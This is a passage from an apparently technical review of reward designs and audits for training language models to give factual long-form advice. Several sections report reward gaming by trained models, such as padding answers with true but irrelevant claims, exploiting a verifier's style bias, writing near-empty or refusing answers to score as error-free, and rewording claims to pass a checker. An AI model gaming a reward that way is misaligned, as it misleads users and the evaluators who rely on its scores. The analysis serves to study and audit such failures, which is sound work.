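That claim depends on the baseline the binary reward was compared with. The team describes its continuous baseline as the share of claims that VeriScore supports, and mentions no relevance term. Meta's ablation had already shown that rewarding precision alone makes answers less helpful, and that adding a relevance term fixes this. Based on Meta's results, a loss on AlpacaEval would be expected for a reward without that term. The experiment shows that a binary reward without a relevance term beats a continuous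 reward without one, but it does not test the reward that Meta recommends.

The stopping rule also complicates the comparison. The team stopped training when a model's score fell too far on any of the general tests, then used the same tests to show that the binary reward preserved general ability, so some of that preservation comes from the rule.

The team's other experiments suggest that judging the whole answer at once matters, as well as refusing partial credit. When the reward was the continuous share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model drifted towards true but less relevant statements. When it was a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles. Reducing VeriScore to two values, with a cutoff at 0.5, still made the model less helpful.

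The binary reward is open to gaming too, by way of very short answers. What holds this back is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before training, and β sets the price of moving. In one test with β at 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors. At 0.003 it kept its detail. A developer who adopts the binary reward without tuning β could end up with an advisor that says almost nothing.

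### Does all-or-nothing suit long advice?

The binary reward worked roughly as one would want for biographies, because the model mostly dropped incorrect claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Longer and more varied answers are harder to train on. Most long answers contain at least one error (see the previous section), so every answer in a group can score 0, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports this problem on a different task, answering questions from stored memories. With four answers in a group and a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the answers in each group got the same score, so training had no useful signal. Larger groups help, but they require writing and checking more answers.

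The binary reward probably avoids this partly because its verifier is lenient. It reads eight passages per answer and checks only for contradictions, so it misses many errors and some answers still score 1. Meta's final model made about 11 unsupported claims per answer, so nearly all its answers would score 0 under a stricter rule that required support for every claim.

Wang, Yang and colleagues did use the stricter rule. Their reward is 1 only if reference documents support every claim, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. They trained on questions whose answers the documents covered. On 100 long factual questions, Qwen3-4B's share of error-free answers rose from 38 to 73 per cent, and its claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On 100 biographies, the error-free share rose from 5 to 44 per cent, but most of that gain probably came from refusals, which counted as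 error-free. The model had learned to refuse about 30 per cent of the questions.

The team then tried to restore the lost detail. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not increase the number of claims. Rewarding a higher number of claims did, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the options tested. The team also compared its 0/1 score with the share of supported claims and found little difference. The share did slightly better when measured by single claims, but this advantage mostly vanished when measured by whole answers. This casts doubt on the idea that continuous scores are the root of the problem.

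I doubt that an all-or-nothing score is right for an advisor. A model's least certain claims are often the local ones the decision depends on, such as the number of free seats on the morning buses. Under the binary reward, an answer that omits the bus figure and one that says it is unknown both score 1, though the second would prompt the mayor to ask the bus operator. A wrong figure also cancels the credit for everything else in the answer, including a well-sourced cost estimate.

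As a compromise, the developer could apply the rule to each paragraph or sentence and average the results. Adding filler to a sentence would then not raise its score, and an error would lower the score of only the sentence containing it. FactAlign's sentence labels, described in the previous section, are similar to this. The developer would still need a relevance term, since a sentence of pure filler would score 1.

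### Doing the searches before training

Another way to deal with the cost and noise of checking is to do most of it before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, KLCF, that uses two things prepared beforehand and needs no searches while the model trains.

The first is a checklist for each question. To build it, the original model answers the question eight times, software extracts the claims, and a verifier compares them with a stored copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims go on the checklist after the software removes repeats and unimportant items. The second is a small model that estimates how likely a claim is to be true without looking anything up. It learns from the claims that Wikipedia supported or contradicted.

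During training, a language model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradicted or missing. The main reward has three parts:

- recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)
- precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)
- truthfulness = the small model's average score for all the claims in the answer

The best mix gave recall and precision a quarter of the weight each and truthfulness half. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting and discourage excessive length.

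The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, under different weights. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32, on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The win rate comes from a different set of questions.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 0.66 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 95.0% |
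| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 36.8% |
| Both, in the best mix | 61.2% | 0.68 | 94.6% |

The pattern resembles Meta's. Rewarding only truth produces accurate answers that people would like less, so the reward also needs something to keep the answers from losing content, which here is the checklist. The win rates near 95 per cent are hard to take at face value, though, because the starting model had no training as an assistant and was easy to beat. The trained models also cover more ground, and automatic judges tend to score such answers higher.

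KLCF scored higher than a GRPO reward based on FActScore when both started from the same raw model, at 61.2 against 54.8 per cent. When both started from a model that had already had supervised training, the FActScore reward had slightly higher precision, at 57.6 against 55.7 per cent, but much lower recall.

With the work running in parallel, scoring an answer took 2 seconds, compared with about 11 for VeriScore, which also ran 33 searches. The preparation took 20 hours, but later runs can reuse it. The paper also reports 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. FActScore therefore took about eight times as long, although the paper gives the ratio as 5.4.

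Li and colleagues acknowledge their method's main limit, which is that it trains a model to say what it already knows and cannot teach it anything new. If the original model is wrong about something, the method may reinforce the mistake, except where Wikipedia corrects it. This limit is acceptable for general knowledge but a problem for the mayor, because a model that has never read the bus operator's counts will not state them correctly in any of its eight attempts. The counts will therefore never reach the checklist, and the advisor will not be penalized for leaving them out.

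### Labelling the reasoning

Calibration-aware generation uses claim checks as labels, without a reward. *Only Say What You Know* argues that a model may consider many claims while reasoning but should commit only to those it has good grounds for.

The training data comes from the model's own answers. The model answers a question and shows its reasoning, and VeriScore finds the share of supported claims in each step of that reasoning. Steps above a threshold are labelled "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 then edits the final answer, removing or softening claims from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this editing raised the share of supported claims from 68 to 80 per cent. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the edited answer, so it learns to label its own steps and to remove or soften claims from the unreliable ones. Smaller models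 then get a second round of training, in which a larger model that has already been trained corrects their output.

The team compared this with its own runs of both rewards discussed above. The scores combine precision and recall, as F1@K does, and are averages over five sets of questions.

| Model | Before training | Continuous reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
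| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards give nearly the same result in every row. They add about 6.5 points to the Llama model that Meta also used, but almost nothing to the two smaller Qwen3 models, on which Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains.

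The different scoring methods don't seem to explain the difference in results. The original binary reward paper reported 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 for biographies before training and 8.6 out of 13.6 after. With a target of 20 correct claims, F1 would rise from about 0.35 to 0.51. In the rerun, Qwen3-8B's score for biographies moved from 39.9 to 40.1. The rerun may have used weaker settings, since teams rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, or the original gain may depend on details such as the documents, the verifier and the value of β. Either way, a developer should not expect the formula alone to reproduce the published improvement.

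The new method's lead also needs some caution. GPT-5 edited the training answers and also powered the checker in the final test, which may favour answers written the way GPT-5 writes. Answers from the three Qwen3 models also became 56 to 63 per cent shorter. The score can fail to reflect the lost content, because recall stops rising once an answer reaches its target number of supported claims.

The labels seem to affect the model's answers. When the team flipped "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the model wrote longer answers, and flipping them the other way made the answers shorter. This could be useful for advice, because a label in the reasoning could become a warning to the client, such as telling the mayor that the advisor is guessing about the buses. But the score for a step is the share of its checkable claims that have support, and a step that consists only of judgement has no checkable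 claims, so the developer would have to decide how to label it.

In another experiment from the same work, Qwen3-14B averaged 57.1 on two of the question sets without help and 65.7 after the new training. Giving the untrained model relevant documents to read raised its average much more, to 84.7, and combining the two raised it to 87.4. For a question about one city, collecting the right documents will probably help more than any reward.

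### Paying for coverage

A model that works from documents can still ignore the most important page. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RioRAG, a reward that measures how informative an answer is by comparing it with nuggets, small pieces of information that a good answer should contain. Software extracts the nuggets and checks them across several sources. Most answers cover some nuggets and miss others, so scores differ within a group of answers, which gives training a clearer signal than an all-or-nothing score would. The team reports better factual recall and faithfulness to the sources on two test sets.

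The mayor's question shows what such a reward changes. Suppose the developer uses the city's documents to list ten points that an answer should cover. The original answer gets seven right, gets the bus figure wrong, and leaves out both the revenue the charge would bring in and the number of city-centre residents who own cars. The table compares coverage (correct points divided by ten) with the smoothed precision from the previous section.

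| Version of the answer | Points right | Points wrong | Points missing | Coverage | *S*/(*T* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.778 |
| Bus figure corrected | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.889 |
| Bus sentence deleted | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| Six true filler claims added | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.867 |
| Two missing points added | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.818 |

Smoothed precision gives a higher reward for deleting the bus sentence or adding filler than for telling the mayor two useful things. Coverage gives no reward for deletion or filler, but it also doesn't penalise errors. An answer with a wrong figure scores the same as one with no figure, and false claims about matters outside the list don't lower the score. The reward therefore needs both measures, as KLCF also found in its ablation.

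The reward then depends on the quality of the list. The 2025 RioRAG preprint warns that automatically extracted nuggets may inherit the biases of the model that extracts them, and a model with no experience advising cities may leave out the buses. For important questions, a transport planner could review the ten points in a few minutes, far less work than checking 16,000 answers.

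## Checking whether the gains are real

Most published gains are reported by the same teams that designed the method, chose the test and ran the checker. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an independent test of five methods. They rebuilt each method in its original setting, then compared all five on one shared model and test. None of the methods reproduced in full, and on the shared test the only clear improvements over the untrained model were one small gain and one that was an artefact.

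### Five methods in their original settings

Three of the five are Meta's online method, FactGRPO, and the preference methods FLAME and FactAlign. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with known answers. KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt and makes the reward depend on it.

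| Method | Result when rebuilt | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Beat ordinary preference training by 2.6 points on biographies, but won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons | 5.6 points and 51.2% |
| FactAlign | Released model gained 2.7 points in F1@100, but a retrained one lost 2.6 | Gain of 24.8 points for the retrained model |
| FactGRPO | Precision rose 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests | 21.2 and 19.5 points |
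| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% | 1.9% to 4.6% |
| FAITH | Precision rose 0.3 points | 1.2 points for the same version |

KnowRL's result matched the published one most closely, but it is weak evidence that the method works. The starting model attempted 449 of 500 questions and got nine right, while the trained model attempted 35 and got two right. The score nearly tripled because it counts only attempted questions. The reward encourages declining, since an attempt with probability *p* of being right earns 3*p* − 1 on average and declining earns 1. Declining therefore earns more whenever *p* is below two thirds.

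Some of the other gaps are due to missing components. Lin and colleagues never released FLAME's reward models, and the judge they used is no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues replaced both. Their FactAlign run left out a set of general preference data. Huang and Chen's own test without that data had also shown a slight loss, so the published gain seems to depend on both that data and the claim labels.

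### One model and one test

For the shared test, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Meta had used, with every method. VeriScore checked the answers to 495 biography prompts and 253 general requests for facts against web search results. The table's filtered columns show precision after a language model removed claims that did not address the request.

| Model | Biographies: claims per answer | Precision | Filtered | General requests: claims per answer | Precision | Filtered |
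|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 29.4 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 26.6 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 28.1 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 33.1 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 25.4 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies, but this is an artefact of how short they are. Its supervised stage trained it on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to three.

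Meta's method produced the small gain. After filtering, its F1 score on biographies, with a target of 20 supported claims, was 0.342, against 0.325 for the untrained model. The difference was statistically significant, but not when the team raised the target to 23.

Meta's method also made the model worse at short questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6 to 23.1 per cent. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model declined to answer 41 per cent of the time instead of 81, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 18.1 to 8.9 per cent. Almost all of this loss was already present after the supervised stage, before the claim reward was applied. Across the methods, the stage after supervised training also had little effect, changing precision and F1 by less than three points, and none of those differences was significant.

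### How much the result refutes

Amatya and colleagues trained Meta's method for only 400 steps on a handful of processors, while Meta's run took about 3,700 steps on 40. In the shorter run, the average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80, a rise smaller than the variation between batches. The model had hardly learned what the reward was meant to teach, so its flat test scores are weak evidence about the reward itself.

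The team also trained a small adapter with LoRA, whereas Meta had updated the whole model. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. The adapter's size is probably not the problem. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that even the smallest adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. But the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about ten times higher for adapters. Amatya and colleagues kept Meta's rate of 0.000001, and Thinking Machines' *lora primer* describes keeping the full-training rate as a common mistake. The run may therefore have been too short and its updates too small, though this is not certain because the adapters in the mathematics experiments worked across a fairly wide range of rates.

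The two reruns described in the previous section also support Meta's results, since both teams trained with a claim-level VeriScore reward only to compare it with their own methods and had no reason to make it look good. *Only Say What You Know* used the same Llama model as the reproduction and reported gains on all five of its question sets, from 4 points on general requests to 10 on a set built for detecting false statements. The smaller Qwen3 models gained almost nothing.

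The reproduction therefore doesn't refute Meta's published gain, but it shows that the recipe doesn't deliver that gain on a small budget. The reruns also suggest that the gain varies from model to model. The evidence against FLAME is a little stronger because the team ran it for 1,000 steps, twice the published number. But the supervised stage used answers from an older Llama model instead of the model's own, which goes against the method's main idea.

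The team trained each of the five methods only once, so it couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. It also used only one small model and English prompts. It wrote to all five groups of original authors about discrepancies, but only one had replied by the time of writing.

The test was sensitive enough to detect a difference of 0.017 in F1 on biographies, so it would very likely have detected a 20-point gain in precision.

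### How much the score depends on the scorer

Amatya and colleagues also changed parts of the scoring while keeping the answers the same. Several of these changes shifted precision more than any of the methods that wrote long answers did, all of which stayed within 7 points of the untrained model.

| Change to the scoring | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Run the scoring a second time | Fewer than half of the answers got an identical list of claims |
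| Filter out irrelevant claims | Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests |
| Check against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision fell by about 20 points |
| Raise the target number of claims from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Leave out answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on general requests rose from 10% to 78% |

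The filter matters because about two fifths of the long answers contained filler claims. Answers with more filler tended to earn a higher reward under Meta's formula, which is consistent with the earlier worked examples. However, 400 steps don't seem to have taught the model to pad, since 36 per cent of Meta's biographies contained filler, the lowest share among methods that give long answers. Meta's own full-length ablation is better evidence that training can teach padding.

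Repetition distorts the score too. VeriScore credited one biography for the claim that its subject was a community leader, then credited it again for the same claim with a typing error. *MedScore* (2025), on medical answers, notes that such repeats can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the repeated claim is true.

The unstable claim lists are probably less of a problem than they sound. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found only one that misstated the original answer and 13 that needed more context to make sense. The paper used a different extractor, but its result suggests that repeated runs mostly differ in how they divide and word the claims. Those differences can still matter for an average score. When Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts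 while testing FactAlign, the two results differed by 1.5 points, more than half the gain they were trying to confirm.

Changing the source altered the ranking as well as the scores. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did, so the lower scores come mostly from what Wikipedia's articles leave out. Meta's method was slightly less precise than the untrained model when checked against web search but significantly more precise when checked against Wikipedia, so a developer's conclusion would have depended on which source they picked.

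Two of the authors then labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Both thought 24 of the 300 were not claims at all. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. They agreed only 78 per cent of the time, so no verifier could have matched both of them much better than that.

These rates would make the published precision an underestimate. The checker accepted 35 per cent of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If 97 per cent of the accepted claims and 35 per cent of the rejected ones are well supported, the true precision is about 57 per cent. This estimate is rough because the rates come from clear-cut claims, and from general requests as well as biographies.

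A model could also improve its score without becoming more accurate. About 23 of every 100 claims would be supported ones that the verifier wrongly rejects. A model that learned to phrase these so that they pass could gain up to 23 points, slightly more than Meta's published gain on biographies. There is no evidence that this happened in Meta's run, but nobody checked the answers by hand to rule it out.

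The errors can also go in the opposite direction, as they mostly did in the hand check of *VeriFastScore* described earlier, so an auditor has to measure the direction separately for each verifier.

### Shorter answers score higher

A model can also raise its precision by writing less. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for answers of 100 to 500 words on the same subjects. On 183 biographies, precision fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 at 200 and 90.5 at about 500. On 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent.

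The team tested three explanations. One was that early errors cause later ones, so the team changed facts in the first sentence of a biography, such as a birth date, and had the model continue. The precision of the later sentences barely changed, going from 90.8 to 91.2 per cent. Another was that precision falls as the amount of preceding text grows. But the precision of a section on someone's career stayed at about 92.5 per cent when the section before it, on their early life, was longer.

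The third explanation was that the model runs out of high-confidence facts. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life, its precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points lower than when it split the same number of words between two parts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of such facts is the main cause.

Later work complicates that conclusion. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks that a computer can mark exactly, such as multiplying matrices. When 15 per cent of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. To test whether early errors cause later ones, they altered earlier items in a task that asks for the matching letter for each letter of a DNA sequence. Errors in those items made later errors more likely. Length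 had a separate effect, which levelled off after about 67 items. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also reports that errors tend to lead to more errors, and that models get the same facts wrong more often in long answers than in short ones.

Advice probably lies between these cases. A list of facts about a city resembles a biography. But if an advisor is wrong early in an answer about how much room is left on the morning buses, it may go on to say that drivers can easily switch to the bus.

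For an audit, the size of the length effect matters more than its cause. Shortening biographies from 500 words to 100 raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points, and the effect may be larger for a weaker model that runs out of reliable facts sooner. A gain of a few points could therefore come entirely from shorter answers. Meta's average gain of 23 points almost certainly did not, since the number of claims per answer fell by only about 13 per cent. The binary reward's gain is harder to judge, because that reward more than halved the number of claims in biographies.

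### An audit before release

An audit of an advisor should start with a few hundred realistic questions that were not used in training. The auditor should compare the trained model with both the ordinary untrained model and the untrained model instructed to write answers as long as the trained model's. Most published comparisons lack this second baseline, which is needed because any gain over it can't be due to length alone.

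1. Check that the reward rose during training. If it didn't, any change in the answers probably came from somewhere else, such as the supervised stage. Train at least twice, so that the difference between two runs shows how much of a gain could be chance.
2. Report the counts behind the score. For each model, give the average number of words and of supported, contradicted and unresolved claims, the share of questions it declined, and the share of answers with no claims. Count correct claims over all questions, including the declined ones, which would have exposed the problem with KnowRL immediately.
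3. Score relevance separately. A language model can mark claims that don't address the question, but its mistakes need checking. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the filter was right about 99 per cent of the claims it kept and 55 per cent of those it removed, so the drops it produced are upper limits. A cheaper test, from *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), checks each sentence against the question alone and discards it if the question is enough to establish it.
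4. Score everything again with a second verifier and a second source. Zhao and colleagues' checker looks in Wikipedia first and searches the web only for what is missing there. It agreed with human annotators on 89 per cent of 786 facts and cost about 7 cents an answer, so scoring three models on 500 questions would cost about 100 dollars. It assumes that every statement is checkable, so the auditor would first have to remove the advice. For the mayor's question, the city's own documents are a better second source than Wikipedia.
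5. Check a sample by hand, without showing which model wrote each claim. Draw equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims from each model. If the verifier wrongly rejects far fewer of the trained model's claims, part of the gain comes from wording. With 50 rejected claims, the margin of error around a figure of 65 per cent is about 13 points, and with 200 it is about 7.
6. Read whole answers, including the highest-scoring ones, those that improved most and some chosen at random. Look for padding and for polite refusals followed by general facts. If the reward uses reference documents, look for copied passages as well. *Copying Is Not Grounding* shows that models trained for faithfulness to their sources learn to copy them, and that common defences only move the problem.

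The following results are invented. They show how an audit could undo an impressive gain on 300 questions from city governments.

| Average per answer | Untrained | Untrained, told to write shorter answers | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 480 | 310 | 310 |
| Claims | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Supported claims | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Contradicted claims | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Supported claims as a share of all claims | 65% | 69% | 77% |
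| Supported and relevant claims | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Supported and relevant claims as a share of all claims | 55% | 62% | 54% |

The developer would report that precision rose from 65 to 77 per cent. Shorter answers account for 4 of those 12 points, and filler, meaning supported but irrelevant claims, accounts for the other 8. The trained model makes as many false claims as the untrained model told to be brief, and fewer claims that are both supported and relevant. A city would get better answers by giving the untrained model that one-line instruction, and it wouldn't have to pay for training.

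Some results should stop a deployment even if the average score has improved:

- The gain disappears when the untrained model writes answers of the same length.
- The gain disappears or reverses under the second verifier, the second source or the relevance filter, and the hand check doesn't show which result is right.
- The trained model gives fewer correct and relevant claims per question, unless reviewers judge that the shorter answers still contain what the client needs.
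- Any general test falls by more than 10 per cent. Chen, Asai and colleagues used this limit to decide when to stop training, and it makes sense as a condition for release too. The tests should include short questions, because Meta's method lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA in the reproduction.
- The hand check finds more errors in the claims that a decision depends on.

Errors on the claims that matter most to a decision should count even if every other measure improves. If an advisor corrected five dates in the history of congestion charging but started getting bus capacity wrong, its precision would rise. The auditor should therefore ask someone who knows the subject to mark the two or three claims in each answer that would change the decision if they were false. The auditor should then report the error rate on those claims separately.

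## Which parts of advice the reward does not score

An advisor could do well on a fact check and still give the mayor bad advice. The decision also depends on claims 9 to 12, which no single source settles, and on choices that are not claims, such as which facts the answer leaves out. These claims and choices can still affect the reward, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend.

### Four kinds of interpretive claim

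The four judgements in the mayor's answer differ in what it would take to settle them.

| Kind | The mayor's example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 9. The charge caused the drop in Eastmere's traffic | A good estimate of what traffic would have done without the charge |
| Comparison | 10. Eastmere is a fair comparison | Agreement on which similarities matter here, then evidence on each |
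| Forecast | 11. Opposition will fade after some months | Polls from the months after the charge begins |
| Recommendation | 12. Bring in the charge before the election | All of the above, and the mayor's own priorities |

Whether a comparison is fair depends on its purpose. If Eastmere has a metro, it may be a good guide to how drivers react to a charge but a poor one to whether buses can carry them. The forecast can be checked eventually, but only if the city acts on the advice. The recommendation may never be checkable, because two advisors who agree on every fact and forecast can still recommend different things if one thinks the mayor cares most about clean air and the other thinks it's re-election.

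Judgements of significance, such as calling Eastmere's result "impressive", are a fifth kind. They usually depend on an unstated comparison, here with what other cities achieved.

### What the software does with a judgement

Suppose the advisor has written the eight checkable claims, seven of them supported, and then adds claim 9. Factual precision depends on how the software handles the new sentence.

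| Treatment of claim 9 | Supported claims | Precision | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extractor drops it | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | Nothing either way |
| The verifier finds no support for it | 7 of 9 | 77.8% | Leaving out causes |
| The extractor splits it into "Eastmere has a charge" and "Eastmere's traffic dropped" | 9 of 10 | 90.0% | Asserting causes, true or not |
| The verifier accepts a newspaper's word for it | 8 of 9 | 88.9% | Repeating the causes that newspapers give |

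A more careful advisor might write that the charge probably caused about half of the drop. If no web page supports this claim, an answer that includes it scores 77.8 per cent, while one with the newspaper's version scores 88.9 per cent, so training favours the newspaper's version.

Causal claims are the most vulnerable to splitting and copying, because news reports routinely state causes. Claims that a comparison is fair are more often dropped by a filter like VeriScore's or left unresolved. If they are left unresolved, the advisor can score better by listing similarities instead. "Eastmere has 210,000 residents and your city has 230,000" will pass if the numbers are right. The mayor then gets the similarities that were easiest to document, without being told whether they matter.

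An advisor can make a forecast checkable by attributing it to someone. "Opposition will fade" has no source, but "transport experts expect opposition to fade" needs only a page quoting two such experts. Because the second claim is about what the experts expect, it can pass even if they are wrong. Training on a reward that accepts it would probably produce more forecasts attributed to vague authorities and fewer that the advisor explains itself.

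A selective extractor drops recommendations, but a single score for the whole answer still rewards each recommendation for the facts around it. This favours options that are better documented. A congestion charge has official evaluations, price lists and years of news coverage, while much less has been written about waiting a year and buying more buses first. Answers in favour of the charge may therefore contain more facts that pass, and training would push the advisor towards the charge for that reason alone.

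### Claims that follow from other claims

Some claims follow from sourced claims but don't appear in any source themselves. Suppose the advisor writes that a drop like Eastmere's would take about 9,300 cars a day off the mayor's roads, which is 15 per cent of 62,000. No web page contains that figure, so a verifier that looks for a matching passage would leave the claim unresolved. Training would then teach the advisor to give the mayor the two numbers without multiplying them.

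*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) puts such claims in a separate category. Five models with tools for searching the web and fetching market data answered 198 questions that users had asked about cryptocurrencies. Another model then compared the claims in each answer with the tools' output. It counted a claim as exact if the output contained it, derived if it followed from the output by aggregation or simple reasoning, and fabricated if nothing in the output supported it.

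| Model | Exact | Derived | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 235B | 74.6% | 23.4% | 1.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 70.2% | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.0% | 31.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 32.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 61.7% | 32.9% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.2 scores 98 per cent if derived claims count as supported and 66 per cent if they don't. That 32-point difference is larger than the 23-point gain from Meta's whole training run. Strict scoring would also lower GPT-5.2's score more than Qwen 235B's, although the two models fabricated about equally little.

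It is hard to say where derivation stops. The instructions to the checking model allow rounding, unit conversion and arithmetic, but they also allow "reasonable interpretations" and do not define them. The advisor's calculation could continue like this:

1. A drop of 15 per cent would take 9,300 cars a day off the road.
2. That is six times the number of free places on the morning buses.
3. The buses therefore can't cope with a charge.

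The arithmetic in sentences 1 and 2 is right, but sentence 2 compares a whole day's cars with one morning's seats. Sentence 3 is a judgement, since some drivers would cycle, share a car or travel later. A lenient verifier could accept all three as derived. This may do little harm in a test designed to catch invented figures, but a model in training would learn how far it can stretch a conclusion before the verifier rejects it. A stricter rule would accept a derived claim only if the answer gives the inputs and the calculation, so that the verifier can repeat it.

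*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for political news answers, extracts only verifiable claims, and its experts mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. Ambiguous claims and claims in legitimate dispute count as true. If claim 9 reached a verifier that used this rule, it would pass even if transport economists were evenly divided about it. The rule is defensible for measuring how often a model states clear falsehoods, which is the team's purpose, but as a training reward it would give an unqualified claim about a disputed question as much credit as a careful one.

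Experts had trouble applying even this simple rule. Their agreement on a held-out set of about 300 claims was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wilde and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how strictly the experts read a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Looking up more facts would not settle how many states "most" requires or what counts as saying so openly.

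The automated judge applied a stricter standard to claims than the experts did. A senior fact checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true, and found that in 60 per cent of them the judge's verdict was correct or the claim was genuinely ambiguous. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. There is therefore no sharp line between checkable and interpretive claims, and verdicts on borderline claims depend partly on how literally the verifier interprets them.

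### True facts with a false message

If the advisor corrects the bus figure to 1,500, all eight of its facts are true, and it could then write two very different answers.

- **In favour of the charge:** 62,000 cars enter the centre every day, traffic has slowed by 18 per cent, Eastmere has a charge, its traffic has dropped by 15 per cent, and national law allows the council to do the same.
- **Against the charge:** The morning buses have room for only 1,500 more passengers, installation will cost 20 million euros, and 58 per cent of residents are opposed.

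Both answers have a factual precision of 100 per cent, and either would mislead a mayor who read nothing else. A formula that also rewards detail gives a higher score to an answer with all eight facts. But the advisor could earn the same score by adding three more facts in favour of the charge.

The reward doesn't score emphasis either. The shortage of bus places counts as one supported claim whether it opens the answer or appears in a subordinate clause at the end.

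The order of the facts can also mislead. Suppose the bus operator cut its timetable and passengers then stopped using the morning buses. An advisor could write, "Passengers deserted the morning buses. The operator cut its timetable." Each sentence is true, but their order suggests that the operator cut the timetable because demand was weak. The mayor might conclude that nobody wants the buses, when restoring the old timetable could bring the passengers back.

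Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automatic checkers notice when a story misleads by reordering events. They had GPT-4o-mini split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a fluent story in the new order. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The shuffled version makes it look as if her going out with John provoked the violence. They named the collection MontageLie, after the film technique.

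The scores below can be read as the chance that a checker rates a true summary above a shuffled one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. In the hardest stories, only 5 to 15 per cent of event pairs had changed order.

| Checker | Average | Hardest stories |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, which checks atomic claims | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
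| DoveScore, which checks claims and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

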